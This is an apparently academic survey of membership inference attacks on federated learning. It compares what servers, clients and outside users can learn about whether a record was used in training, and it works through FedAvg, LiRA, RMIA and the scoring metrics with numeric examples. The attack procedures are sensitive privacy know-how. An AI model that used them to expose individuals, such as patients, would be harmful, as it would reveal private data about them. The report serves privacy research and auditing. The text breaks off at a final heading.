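# Membership inference against federated models: attacks during training and attacks on the finished model

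## Federated training, membership inference and how attacks are scored

Federated learning trains one model on data that stays with the many parties who hold it. A central server sends the model out, each party trains it further on its own records, and the server averages the results. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, whose photos and typed messages would be useful for training but are too private to collect. Hospitals that want a shared diagnostic model have a similar problem with patient files.

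Membership inference is an attack on trained models, federated or not. The attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training data. Keeping the data local does not rule this out, because the model is shared and carries traces of the records.

### One round of federated averaging

The parties that hold data are the clients. Training runs in rounds, and a typical round, as Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe it, goes like this:

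1. The server picks the clients that will take part. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each chosen client downloads the global model, meaning the shared model as the previous round left it.
3. Each client trains that model on its own records, often for several passes.
4. Each client sends back a client update, which is either its new version of the model or the difference between that version and the global model.
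5. The server averages the updates into a new global model.

The average gives more weight to clients with more data. If client *k* holds *n_k* records, the participating clients hold *n* records between them, and *w^k* is the model that client *k* produced in round *t*, then the next global model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters, and the formula applies to each one separately. If three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When local training leaves one parameter at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.90 respectively, the new global value is 0.30 + 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.51, and the smallest hospital contributes least even though its parameter changed most.

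In a "cross-silo" federation, Avent and colleagues count 2 to 100 clients, each an organisation with a lot of data, a stable connection and the option to join every round. A "cross-device" federation has a million to ten billion phones or other devices, each with a little data. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them per round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds, and any one device will probably take part only once. This difference matters for privacy because repeated training leaves a stronger trace of a record in the model, and a hospital's record may be used hundreds of times while a text message on a phone may be used in only one round.

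Every round also produces a new global model, and anyone who receives it can keep a copy, called a snapshot here. McMahan and colleagues wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", since the server has no use for them after averaging, but the algorithm doesn't stop a server or client from saving everything it sends or receives.

### A yes-or-no question about one record

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, ask the basic question of whether a given record was in a model's training data. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, write the attack as a function that takes a record and a model and returns 1 for "member" or 0 for "non-member".

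Membership inference can reveal sensitive information even though the attacker already has the record. Suppose several hospitals train a model on patients with a particular disease, for example to choose a drug dose. Someone who has a patient's lab results from another source, and learns that those results were used to train the model, has learned the diagnosis. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, give the example of medical studies that compare sick people with healthy ones, where learning which group someone belongs to reveals whether they are sick. In federated training, an attack can also identify the client that held the record. If the client is a hospital, this reveals where the patient was treated.

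Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that when an attack answers "yes, this person's record was in the training data", it rarely proves anything about the person. Unless the training data cover a whole population, somebody else might share the details that the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being the one in the data. This objection is strong for a shopping history with a few coarse fields, but much weaker for a genome, which hardly anyone shares. They also argue that attacks make too many mistakes for a "yes" to be good evidence, but whether that is so depends on how the mistakes are measured.

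### Why training leaves a trace

Training reduces the loss, which measures how wrong the model is on one record. Models that sort records into classes usually use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a probability of 0.30 gives a loss of about 1.20.

The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves each parameter a small step the other way:

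$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here *b* is a small batch of training records, *ℓ* is the loss on that batch, *∇* denotes its gradient and *η* sets the step size. Each client repeats this update many times in step 3 of the round. Each update lowers the loss on the records in the batch, but helps other records only as far as they resemble those in the batch. Membership inference exploits this difference.

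When the asymmetry is large on average, the model has overfitted. Yeom and colleagues measure overfitting by the generalization error, the expected loss on fresh records minus the expected loss on training records. They prove that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference but not necessary, because a malicious training procedure can produce a model that generalizes well and still lets an attacker identify its training records.

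Honest training can do something similar on a small scale, because large models fit some records individually. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measure how much a training procedure memorizes a record as the probability that the model labels it correctly when trained on the full dataset, minus that probability when only that record is left out. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, because the model can learn to label it from the other cat photographs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scorers were atypical or mislabelled pictures. Removing those 32% lowered the model's accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. Memorizing unusual records is therefore useful, and a developer can't prevent it without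 losing some accuracy.

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, attacked models that generalize reasonably well and found the same sort of record at risk. The exposed records tended to be outliers, far from the typical member of their class. This is bad for patients with rare presentations, whose records are the most likely to be identified as training data.

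Repetition also strengthens the trace a record leaves in a model. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 44 million parameters once over a dataset, then trained the same design twice over half of that dataset, keeping the total amount of training equal. The attack's AUC, a score on which 0.5 means guessing, rose from 0.620 to 0.744. The trace is also stronger when there are few records with many features. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, Bertoli (2026) attacked a four-client federation that the US standards institute NIST had set up as a public challenge. Its models predicted the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants per plant, and the attacker's pool of possible members held at most 95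 plants per client. With so few examples and so many variants, a model can fit each plant almost individually. Human genetic studies, where privacy matters, also have few records and many variants.

### Scoring an attack

Researchers who test an attack need to know which records the model was trained on, so they train it themselves. They hold some records out of training, run the attack on a mixture of members and non-members, and count how many it classifies correctly. The non-members must come from the same source as the members. Hayes and colleagues note that several attacks on language models reached an AUC of about 0.8 when the non-members were texts written after the model's training data ended. An attack can do well on such a test by detecting that a text is new.

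Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker labels every record above some threshold as a member. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members labeled as members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members labeled as members. Balanced accuracy is the share of correct labels when members and non-members are equally common. AUC, short for "area under the curve", needs no threshold. It is the chance that the attack scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member.

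An invented example shows how AUC and balanced accuracy can mislead. Suppose an attack on a hospital model treats a low loss as a sign of membership, and is tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. A low loss occurs for 800 of the members and 400 of the non-members, the rest have a high loss, and the ranking within the low-loss and high-loss groups is random. The attack always ranks a member above a non-member when the member has a low loss and the non-member a high one, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for a random pair. Both fall in the same group with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44, and the attack then ranks the member higher half the time, which adds 0.22. The AUC is therefore 0.70, and labelling everyone in the low-loss group as members gives a balanced accuracy of 70%, so the attack looks decent.

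At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker may wrongly accuse at most one non-member in a thousand. The attacker goes down the list from the lowest loss and has to stop before the second non-member. The low-loss group is a random mix of two members for every non-member, so the attacker finds only about four members out of a thousand before stopping.

Compare a narrower attack that recognises 50 unusual patients with certainty and guesses blindly about everyone else.

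| | Loss attack | Narrow attack |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.525 |
| Best balanced accuracy | 70% | 52.5% |
| Members found at 0.1% FPR | about 4 of 1,000 | about 52 of 1,000 |

By AUC the narrow attack is close to worthless. For the 50 patients it is a disaster.

If anything, the invented loss attack performs better than the real one. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) ran the real attack on an image classifier that was right on 92% of new pictures. The attack's balanced accuracy was 60%, but it found no members at an FPR of 0.1%. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it should have been most certain, it was right 48% of the time. It was right about all of the 1% with the highest loss, but identifying non-members hardly threatens anyone. The attack does poorly at finding members because an easy picture has a low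 loss whether or not the model trained on it. Attacks that allow for each record's difficulty, usually by training extra models for comparison, do far better at low FPRs.

For this reason, Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to report TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and most of the field has done so. Some papers still report only accuracy or AUC, a practice Baidoo and Diboo criticized in November 2026 in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends balanced accuracy when a missed member and a false accusation are about equally bad. For copyright searches, where missing a member is worse, it proposes measuring how many non-members an attack can rule out while still identifying nearly all members.

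Even a low FPR can flatter an attack, because outside the laboratory members are usually rare. If a share *p* of the people whom the attacker might test are members, the fraction of accusations that are correct, the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Jebreel and colleagues set *p* at 10% and require a precision of at least 95% before they call an attack reliable. In the invented example, accusing the whole low-loss group gives a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 40%. Precision is then 18%, so more than four in five accusations are false. The narrow attack at an FPR of 0.1% reaches a precision of about 85%, and it meets the 95% requirement only if the attacker stops at the 50 certain cases. Their doubts about weak attacks are well founded, but the same arithmetic shows that it takes little for an attack to become dangerous to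 a few people.

### Two senses of "inference"

The word "inference" has two meanings in this field. In "membership inference" it means drawing a conclusion about a record, but engineers also use it for running a finished model to get predictions. An inference-stage attack is membership inference by someone who has only the finished model. A training-stage attack uses what the attacker could observe or alter while the model was being trained.

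Bai and colleagues make the same distinction between ordinary and federated learning. When one company trains a model on pooled data, the typical attacker is a customer who gets access to it after release. In a federation, the likely attackers are the server and the other clients, who receive successive versions of the model during training. After 500 rounds, one of these insiders may hold 500 snapshots, while an outsider has only the finished model. A good attack can find traces of some training records in the finished model alone. The question for the rest of this report is how much more an attacker gains from observing training.

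## What each attacker can see

An attacker's view consists of the models, updates and side knowledge the attacker has observed. This view matters more than who the attacker is. A curious engineer at the company that runs the server and a thief who has copied the server's disk have the same view, so they can draw the same conclusions.

### The five views

Write $w_t$ for the global model after $t$ rounds, so that $w_0$ is the starting point and $w_T$ is the finished model.

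| Attacker | Global models | Client updates | Side knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who can only query | Predictions of $w_T$ on chosen inputs | None | Perhaps the training recipe |
| Holder of the weights | $w_T$ in full | None | Perhaps the training recipe |
| Client | Each one it received, usually including $w_T$ | Its own | Its own records |
| Server that receives separate updates | All, from $w_0$ to $w_T$ | Every upload | Who took part in each round |
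| Server under secure aggregation | All, from $w_0$ to $w_T$ | Only the sum for each round | Who took part in each round |

A user who can only query the model sends inputs and gets back predictions, usually a probability for each class. Such a user may also know details of the model and its training. For example, the outside attacker in *Explainable Federated Learning via Global-Local Attribution Alignment* (2026) knows the training algorithm, its settings, the model's architecture and the number of clients, but not which client held which record.

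Many people can obtain the model's weights, or parameters. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz and colleagues) notes that a company may install the finished model on hundreds of millions of devices, and that anyone who fully compromises one device can read the whole model. An attacker with the weights can run any query the user could, and can also compute gradients and the values inside the network. Researchers disagree about how much this extra access helps. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) derives, under some assumptions about how a trained model's parameters are distributed, that the best attack depends only on the loss, so having the weights would give no advantage over queries. *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024) shows that this conclusion fails for stochastic gradient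 descent, the batch-by-batch training that federated clients use, where the best attack needs the weights.

A client sees the global models of the rounds that it joins. It also knows its own upload, which it can subtract from the average. In the notation of federated averaging, client *k* can compute

$$w_{t+1} - \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k = \sum_{j \neq k} \frac{n_j}{n} w_{t+1}^j$$

if it knows its own weight in the average. The right-hand side is the combined contribution of everybody else. With only two clients, "everybody else" is one client, and the attacker has that client's upload exactly. With more clients the contributions blur together. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, measured this on a federation that classified small photographs: a client's attack was right 89.0% of the time with two participants and 67.2% with five.

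A server that receives separate updates does not need to do the subtraction. It can examine each client's upload individually and trace a record to the client that held it. It can also compare clients with one another. *United We Defend* (2026) includes an attack called FedMIA, which uses the other clients' uploads to estimate what an upload looks like when the client has not trained on the record.

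Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the uploads. The server divides that sum by the total weight to get the new global model, so it learns nothing from the sum that it couldn't learn from the global model. It then sees about as much as a client that takes part in every round and has no data. The protocol doesn't always keep clients' uploads secret. *Immersion and Invariance-based Coding for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) notes that a server can sometimes recover them from several successive global models.

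Some attackers don't fit a row exactly. *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (Hayashitani, Mori and Teranishi, 2024) also includes eavesdroppers, who intercept traffic between a client and the server. An eavesdropper sees what the client sees, except the client's records, and encrypting the connection prevents this. Engineers and analysts inside the organisation may see more than any client. Kairouz and colleagues mention that these insiders may hold successive models from several training runs with different settings.

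### Why a larger view cannot hurt

An insider should do at least as well as an outsider who has only the finished model. The argument has three steps:

1. The finished model is part of the insider's view.
2. The insider can run any test that the outsider can run, by ignoring everything else.
3. So the best test on the insider's view is at least as strong as the best test on the finished model.

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) contains a precise version of the last step. Imagine two worlds that differ in one record, which is missing from the training data in one and present in the other. Training involves chance, so the attacker's view has a probability distribution in each world: call it *P* without the record and *Q* with it. The trade-off function *T(P, Q)* takes a false-positive rate α and gives the smallest share of members that any test must miss at that rate. For any procedure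 *Proc* that processes what the attacker observed, the paper proves that

$$T(\mathrm{Proc}(P), \mathrm{Proc}(Q)) \geq T(P, Q)$$

Let *P* and *Q* describe the insider's complete view, and let *Proc* delete everything except $w_T$. The inequality then means that, at every false-positive rate, the best outsider misses at least as many members as the best insider. This applies to an attacker who may accuse only one non-member in a thousand as well as to one who cares only about average performance. *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) treats the inequality as an axiom that any definition of differential privacy must satisfy.

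The mathematics is solid, but each step has a condition attached when it meets a real federation.

Among insiders, the server certainly has the finished model, because it computes that model with or without secure aggregation. A client may not have it. A phone that took part only in round 40 of 500 has seen one early model, and it gets the finished one only if the company installs it there. If the company then trains the model further on its own data before release, no client has the released version.

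The insider can copy the outsider's test only if the insider has the same side knowledge. Nasr and colleagues separate attackers who already have some confirmed members, and can train an attack on them, from attackers who have none. An outsider with several thousand confirmed members might well beat a server with none. The two attackers must also target the same training run. On hospital discharge records from Texas, Nasr and colleagues' server attack was right 66.4% of the time, against 68.3% for an attacker who had only the finished weights of a model trained in one place. The server attack did worse because the models were different, not because the server observed more. Nasr and colleagues explain that averaging dilutes each client's influence.

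Finally, the conclusion applies to the best possible test, which compares how probable the observations are in each world. That requires *P* and *Q*, which nobody has for a real neural network. Actual attackers have to estimate, and they can use extra data badly. *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (Jagielski, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker who combines yes-or-no verdicts from each version of a model gains nothing from having several versions, while one who keeps the detailed scores gains a lot. A published attack that does worse with more snapshots is therefore evidence of a poor attack, and an auditor shouldn't conclude from it that the snapshots were harmless.

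### Three clients and one number

The argument guarantees that the insider does no worse than an attacker who sees only the finished model. Whether the insider does better depends on the details, and a model with a single parameter is enough to show how much they matter.

Clients A, B and C each hold one record, which is a number *v*. The loss is $(w-v)^2/2$, so its gradient is $w - v$. With a step size of 0.5, one step of local training gives

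$$w - 0.5(w - v) = \frac{w+v}{2}$$

which is halfway between the current model and the client's record. Training starts at $w = 0$, each client takes one step per round, and the server averages the uploads equally. The curious client is C, who holds 2. In world one, A holds 1 and B holds 3. In world two, both hold 2. C would like to know whether the record 3 was in the training data.

Suppose that everyone takes part in round one.

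| | A uploads | B uploads | C uploads | New global model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World one | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| World two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The three records average 2 in both worlds, so each round moves the global model halfway to 2, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. C would learn nothing about the 3 even from a thousand saved snapshots. A server under secure aggregation would learn nothing either, because it sees only the sum of the uploads, which is the same in both worlds (3.0 in the first round). A server that receives separate uploads can tell the worlds apart after one round. B started from 0 and uploaded 1.5, so B's record is 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3.

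Now suppose that only B takes part in round one and everyone joins from round two. The global model after round one is 1.5 in world one and 1.0 in world two. C downloads it at the start of round two and sees the difference without access to anyone's upload. From then on, both versions move halfway to 2 in every round, so the gap between them halves each time. It is 0.25 after round two, 0.125 after round three, and about 0.0005 after round eleven. Training ends there, with finished models of 1.9995 and 1.9990. A user whose queries return two decimal places gets 2.00 from both.

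With exact arithmetic, someone who had the weights and knew every other detail of the training could still tell the two worlds apart from a gap of 0.0005. But real training is random, if only because the order of the records varies. If this randomness gives each model a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the worlds are 50 standard deviations apart in C's snapshot from round one and 0.05 apart in the finished model. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* measures privacy by this ratio of gap to standard deviation, and rates protection as reasonable at 0.5 or less and as almost none at 6. At 0.05, the best possible test on the finished model is right about 51% of the time if the two worlds are equally likely.

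The same numbers show that the views of clients and servers can't be ranked from smaller to larger. In the version where everyone takes part and secure aggregation is on, the server can work out that the three records sum to 6. C can do that too, and can then subtract its own 2 to learn that A's and B's records sum to 4. Because C knows its own record, it can also tell whether the records of A, B and C are 1, 3, 2 or 1, 2, 3, which the server cannot.

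In this tiny model, a server that receives separate uploads can also compute C's record, so it sees everything that C sees. With thousands of records and many local steps, the server can seldom recover the data exactly from an upload, so the client knows records that the server doesn't. A server and clients that pool their information see the most. Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) warn in *The Federation Strikes Back* that dishonest clients become more dangerous when they collude.

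### Where the line between the stages falls

*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), published by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) with NIST, sorts attacks into those that target the updates shared during training and those that target the model "after training has finished". Sorting attacks by timing works for most purposes, but it is misleading when the attacker collects information at one time and runs the attack at another.

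If a hospital saves every global model it receives in 2026, an employee who finds the files in 2031 can run an attack on them. This is a training-stage attack even though the computation happens five years after training, because the employee has a client's view, with every snapshot the hospital saved and the hospital's own records. The delay makes the attack worse, since the employee can use methods invented in the meantime. Even in the laboratory, the inference usually happens late. Nasr and colleagues' attack model takes in measurements from all the saved versions at once, so it can't start until the last one has arrived.

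An attacker can also get a training-stage view from published or stolen checkpoints, which are intermediate models that a developer saved during training. Someone who downloads $w_{100}$, $w_{200}$ and $w_T$ has such a view without having taken part in the training, though it is somewhat smaller than a client's. Neither the date of an attack nor the attacker's place outside the federation is therefore enough to determine which stage the attack belongs to.

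A released model that the developer later updates is harder to place. The attacker only ever meets finished products, but has two of them. Jagielski and colleagues explain why this matters with the simplest possible "model", an average. Suppose that a company publishes the average $\mu_0$ of 1,000 records, adds 10 records, and publishes the new average $\mu_1$ of all 1,010. Anyone can compute

$$\frac{1010\,\mu_1 - 1000\,\mu_0}{10}$$

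which is the average of the 10 new records alone. Inferring membership from an average works when each record has many more features than there are records. With 100 features per record, 1,010 records are far too many to attack, and 10 are few enough. Real models leak in the same way, if less neatly. On a dataset of clothing pictures, access to the model before and after the update raised the accuracy of Jagielski and colleagues' attack on the new records from 52% to 79%.

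The older release is effectively a snapshot of the training that produced the newer one, so the attack belongs with those made during training. Nasr and colleagues similarly treat attacks on a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data) as a special case of attacks on federated learning. Their attacker could also tell, with 58% to 64% accuracy, whether a member came from the original data or the new data.

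A client that joins late doesn't see the earlier models. In the three-client example, if C first joins in round twelve, it downloads a model in which the gap has shrunk to 0.0005 and almost no evidence about B remains. The evidence fades because B trained alone in round one. With neural networks, however, later models often reveal more. When Nasr and colleagues gave their server attack five snapshots from the first 25 passes over the data, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 85.1% for five snapshots spread over passes 100 to 300. They think models learn general features in the early passes and fit the outliers in the later ones. A client that leaves early and never gets the finished model may therefore be less able to infer membership than a stranger who can query it.

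Privacy theorists also distinguish attackers by what they observe. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) compares two adversaries who have the same knowledge of the architecture, the loss, the starting point and all the other records. One sees every intermediate model and the other sees only the last. The *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), from the European Union's data protection supervisor, takes a similar approach to the law. It tells organisations to assess separately whether the exchanged updates and the resulting model reveal personal data. *Efficient Full-Stack Private Federated Deep Learning with Post-Quantum Security* (2025) further divides attacks during training into those on clients' uploads and those on the intermediate global models. This distinction is useful because the uploads of A and B differed between the worlds in a round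 where the global models were identical.

Whether an attacker is passive or active is a separate matter. A passive attacker only observes, while an active one changes the models it sends. Nasr and colleagues also list observation and interference as separate criteria. Zhao and colleagues apply the distinction to both servers and clients, either of which can be "honest-but-curious" and follow the rules, or malicious and break them. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) objects that "passive" and "active" describe phases of the life cycle and give little information about what an attacker can do.

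Active attacks have to begin during training, because nobody can alter a training run that is over. Passive attacks can happen during training or on the finished model. For example, a server that stores every upload without interfering is passive throughout training. An active attacker may also see very little. Someone who slips altered records into a company's pooled data and then queries the released model has interfered with training but observed nothing until the model was released.

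### The survey's comparison

In their survey, Bai and colleagues set attacks on centralised learning, meaning training on pooled data, beside attacks on federated learning:

| | Centralised learning | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Model consumer | Server, client or eavesdropper |
| Attack phase | Inference | Training |
| What the attacker learns about a record | Model output, intermediate computation | Gradient, model output, intermediate computation |
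| Which models the attacker has | Target model | Target model and historical versions |
| Active strategy | Poisoning the data | Poisoning the model |
| Defender | Owner of the data or model | Server or client |
| Defence phase | Training and inference | Training |
| What defences protect | Model output | Updates and historical models |

Researchers have mostly studied attacks by insiders. Of the 24 attacks on federated learning that Bai and colleagues classify, only four involve an outsider, and by "outsider" they mainly mean an eavesdropper who intercepts models during training.

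An outside attacker may have access only to the finished federated model. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki (2026) tested this case in *Res-MIA*, using an image classifier trained across ten clients with 5,000 pictures each. The attacker could only send pictures to the finished model and read its confidence. The attacker blurred each picture in stages and recorded how fast the confidence fell. This gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for an attack that used the loss.

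The attack reached an AUC of 0.88, but at the threshold that found 80% of the members, it also wrongly flagged 19% of the non-members. If one person in ten were a member, about a third of the people flagged would be members. Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki don't report how many members the attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, so it is hard to say whether it would endanger anyone in particular. The attack does show that a federated model can leak membership information to people who never observed a round of its training.

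The centralised column also has a gap, because the table lists historical versions only under federated learning. A company that trains on pooled data also gives its customers historical versions if it publishes its checkpoints or releases an update every month. The phase of an attack depends on who received which models, and federated learning matters because it has to send intermediate models to its clients.

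The table's omission of the outsider also affects its rows on defence. For federated learning, they list protection for updates and historical models but none for the finished model's output. A group of hospitals could encrypt every upload and delete every snapshot, and strangers could still query the model it released. CDEI likewise notes that cryptographic methods that hide updates during training leave the trained model exposed, and that protecting it takes a separate defence such as differential privacy.

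## Membership inference from the finished model

An attacker who has access to a federated model only after its release can usually see only the probabilities it returns for inputs the attacker chooses. The oldest attack needs nothing else. Later attacks also need data resembling the training data, and the strongest may need enough computing power to train hundreds of models. Researchers developed nearly all of these attacks on centrally trained models. The attacks also apply to federated models because users query both kinds of model in the same way, but averaging across clients changes how much the attacks can reveal.

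### A threshold on the loss

The simplest attack is the loss attack from the first section, which calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below some cutoff. Yeom and colleagues used the average loss on the training data as the cutoff, though an outsider would have to estimate that average. The attack needs only one query per record, and they found that it came close to the accuracy of a much more complex attack that trains its own models for comparison.

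The loss-threshold attack is weak at low false-positive rates because it uses one cutoff for easy and hard records alike. On the image classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested, it did no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%. Researchers now use it mainly as a baseline.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues replaced the fixed cutoff with a rule that the attacker learns from examples:

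1. The attacker collects data that resemble the target's training data and trains several "shadow" models on parts of them, copying the target's design as closely as possible.
2. The attacker knows which records went into each shadow model, so each of its predictions can be labelled "in" or "out".
3. The attacker trains a classifier, one for each class of record, to tell "in" predictions from "out" predictions.
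4. The attacker queries the target model about the record of interest and passes the prediction to the classifier.

An attacker without similar data can generate some, for example by altering random records until the target model classifies them confidently. On models trained on 10,000 shopping records, the attack had a median accuracy of 94% for models trained by Google's cloud service and 74% for those trained by Amazon's. With only synthetic shadow data, it still reached 90% against the Google models.

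Those figures are out of date. When Carlini and colleagues re-ran the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, its balanced accuracy was 59.6%, against 59.4% for the loss threshold. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found 0.3% of the members. The classifier applies the same rule to every picture of a cat, so it still can't tell a picture that is easy to classify from one the model memorized. Later attacks kept the comparison models, now usually called reference models, and used them to judge each record separately.

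### LiRA: a separate comparison for each record

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), approximates the test that is the best possible by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That test compares how probable the observation is with and without the record in the training data. To make the comparison feasible, LiRA uses only one number from the model, its confidence *p* in the record's correct class, and estimates by experiment how *p* is distributed in each case.

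The attacker trains many reference models, half with the record and half without it, and notes each one's confidence. Confidences pile up near 0 and 1, so LiRA rescales them:

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The rescaled values roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker computes the mean and variance for the models trained with the record (μ_in, σ²_in) and without it (μ_out, σ²_out), and then queries the target model. If its rescaled confidence is φ_obs, the score is

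$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\, \mu_{in}, \sigma_{in}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{obs};\, \mu_{out}, \sigma_{out}^2)}$$

where each term is the height of the normal curve at φ_obs.

In an invented example, a hospital model gives 95% confidence for each of two patients, so both have the same loss and a φ_obs of 2.94. All the standard deviations are 1.

| | Typical patient | Rare case |
|---|---|---|
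| Mean φ without the record | 3.0 (95% confidence) | −1.0 (27% confidence) |
| Mean φ with the record | 3.4 (97% confidence) | 2.5 (92% confidence) |
| Λ at φ_obs = 2.94 | 0.9 | about 2,100 |

Any decent model would give 95% for the typical patient, and this output is very slightly more likely if the patient's record was absent from the training data. For the rare case, the same output is about 2,100 times more likely if the record was in the training data. A loss threshold would treat the two patients alike because the model gives 95% for both.

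With 256 reference models, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and 2.2% at 0.001%. On CIFAR-100, which has the same number of pictures divided into 100 classes, it found 27.6% and 11.2% at the same two rates. Each of these small models took about six minutes to train, so training all 256 takes about a day on one machine. For a large model, the same procedure takes too much compute to be practical.

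The full attack also requires the attacker to know the target records before training. An "offline" version needs less computation because it trains only models without those records, then measures how unusual the observed confidence would be for a non-member. In the example, only about one non-member in 25,000 would score as high as the rare case. Carlini and colleagues reported that the offline version found at most 20% fewer members than the full one, but others have found a much larger loss. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) measured 3.3% for the offline version and 10.3% for the full one. An outsider who can't retrain for every target should therefore expect the offline version's weaker result.

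### Getting by with fewer models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, reduced the number of reference models by adding a comparison with other people's records. Their attack, RMIA, first computes how much more confident the target model is about a record than the reference models are on average. If the target gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and the reference models average 0.30, this gain is 3. The attacker then computes the gain for thousands of other records from the same population. The score of record *x* is the share of those records *z* that *x* beats:

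$$\text{Score}(x) = \Pr_z\left[\frac{\text{gain}(x)}{\text{gain}(z)} \geq \gamma\right]$$

The margin γ is 1 or slightly more. If only one population record in a thousand has a gain above 3, the score is 0.999. With γ = 1, accusing everyone who scores at least 0.999 should give a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This helps an outsider, who has no confirmed members to use in setting a cutoff.

With a single reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA had an AUC of 0.69, while offline LiRA was close to guessing at 0.53. With 254 reference models, RMIA and full LiRA both had an AUC of 0.72, and at a false-positive rate of 0.01% RMIA found 4.3% of the members and LiRA 3.4%. Jebreel and Sánchez cite other tests in which LiRA finds more members than RMIA once the attacker has more than 128 reference models. The choice between them seems to depend on how many reference models the attacker can train. LiRA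 is still the usual baseline, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes another way to reduce computation, which is to train the reference models partly on the target's own predictions so that they resemble it more closely.

All these attacks depend on reference models that closely imitate the target. For a federated model, an outsider would ideally rerun the federation, dividing similar data among simulated clients and averaging their models for as many rounds. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that every attack they tested got worse when the reference models were trained on a different set of images than the target, although RMIA held up best.

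### Well-trained models leak less

Jebreel and Sánchez argue that the published results overstate how well LiRA works, because the target models were far too confident about their training data. When they reproduced the original set-up on CIFAR-10, the models classified 93.6% of new images correctly, but their average loss on new images was 71 times their loss on training images. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as random changes to the training images, cut this ratio to 1.9 and raised accuracy slightly, to 94.1%. Starting from a model already trained on other images raised accuracy to 97%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that LiRA identified fell from 10.3% to 2.7% with the remedies, and to 0.5% with both the remedies and pretraining.

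Jebreel and Sánchez also withheld the target model's scores for known members and non-members, which most tests use to choose the cutoff but real attackers don't have. An outsider has to choose the cutoff from the reference models, and one that suits them may not suit the target. When Jebreel and Sánchez aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% on the models with the remedies, they got 0.033% on average. 91% of accusations were correct if one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% if one in a hundred was.

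Repeating the attack with new random choices changed which members it found. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, found the same for six of the seven attacks they compared. The exception was the loss threshold, which involves no randomness. On average, two runs of the same attack shared less than 40% of the members that either of them found. This makes a single accusation less reliable, as Jebreel and Sánchez say, but members are still exposed to an attacker who repeats the attack and accuses only the records that every run flags. When Wang and colleagues did this, LiRA and two other attacks were right more than 95% of the time, on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members.

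### Res-MIA: an attack on a finished federated model

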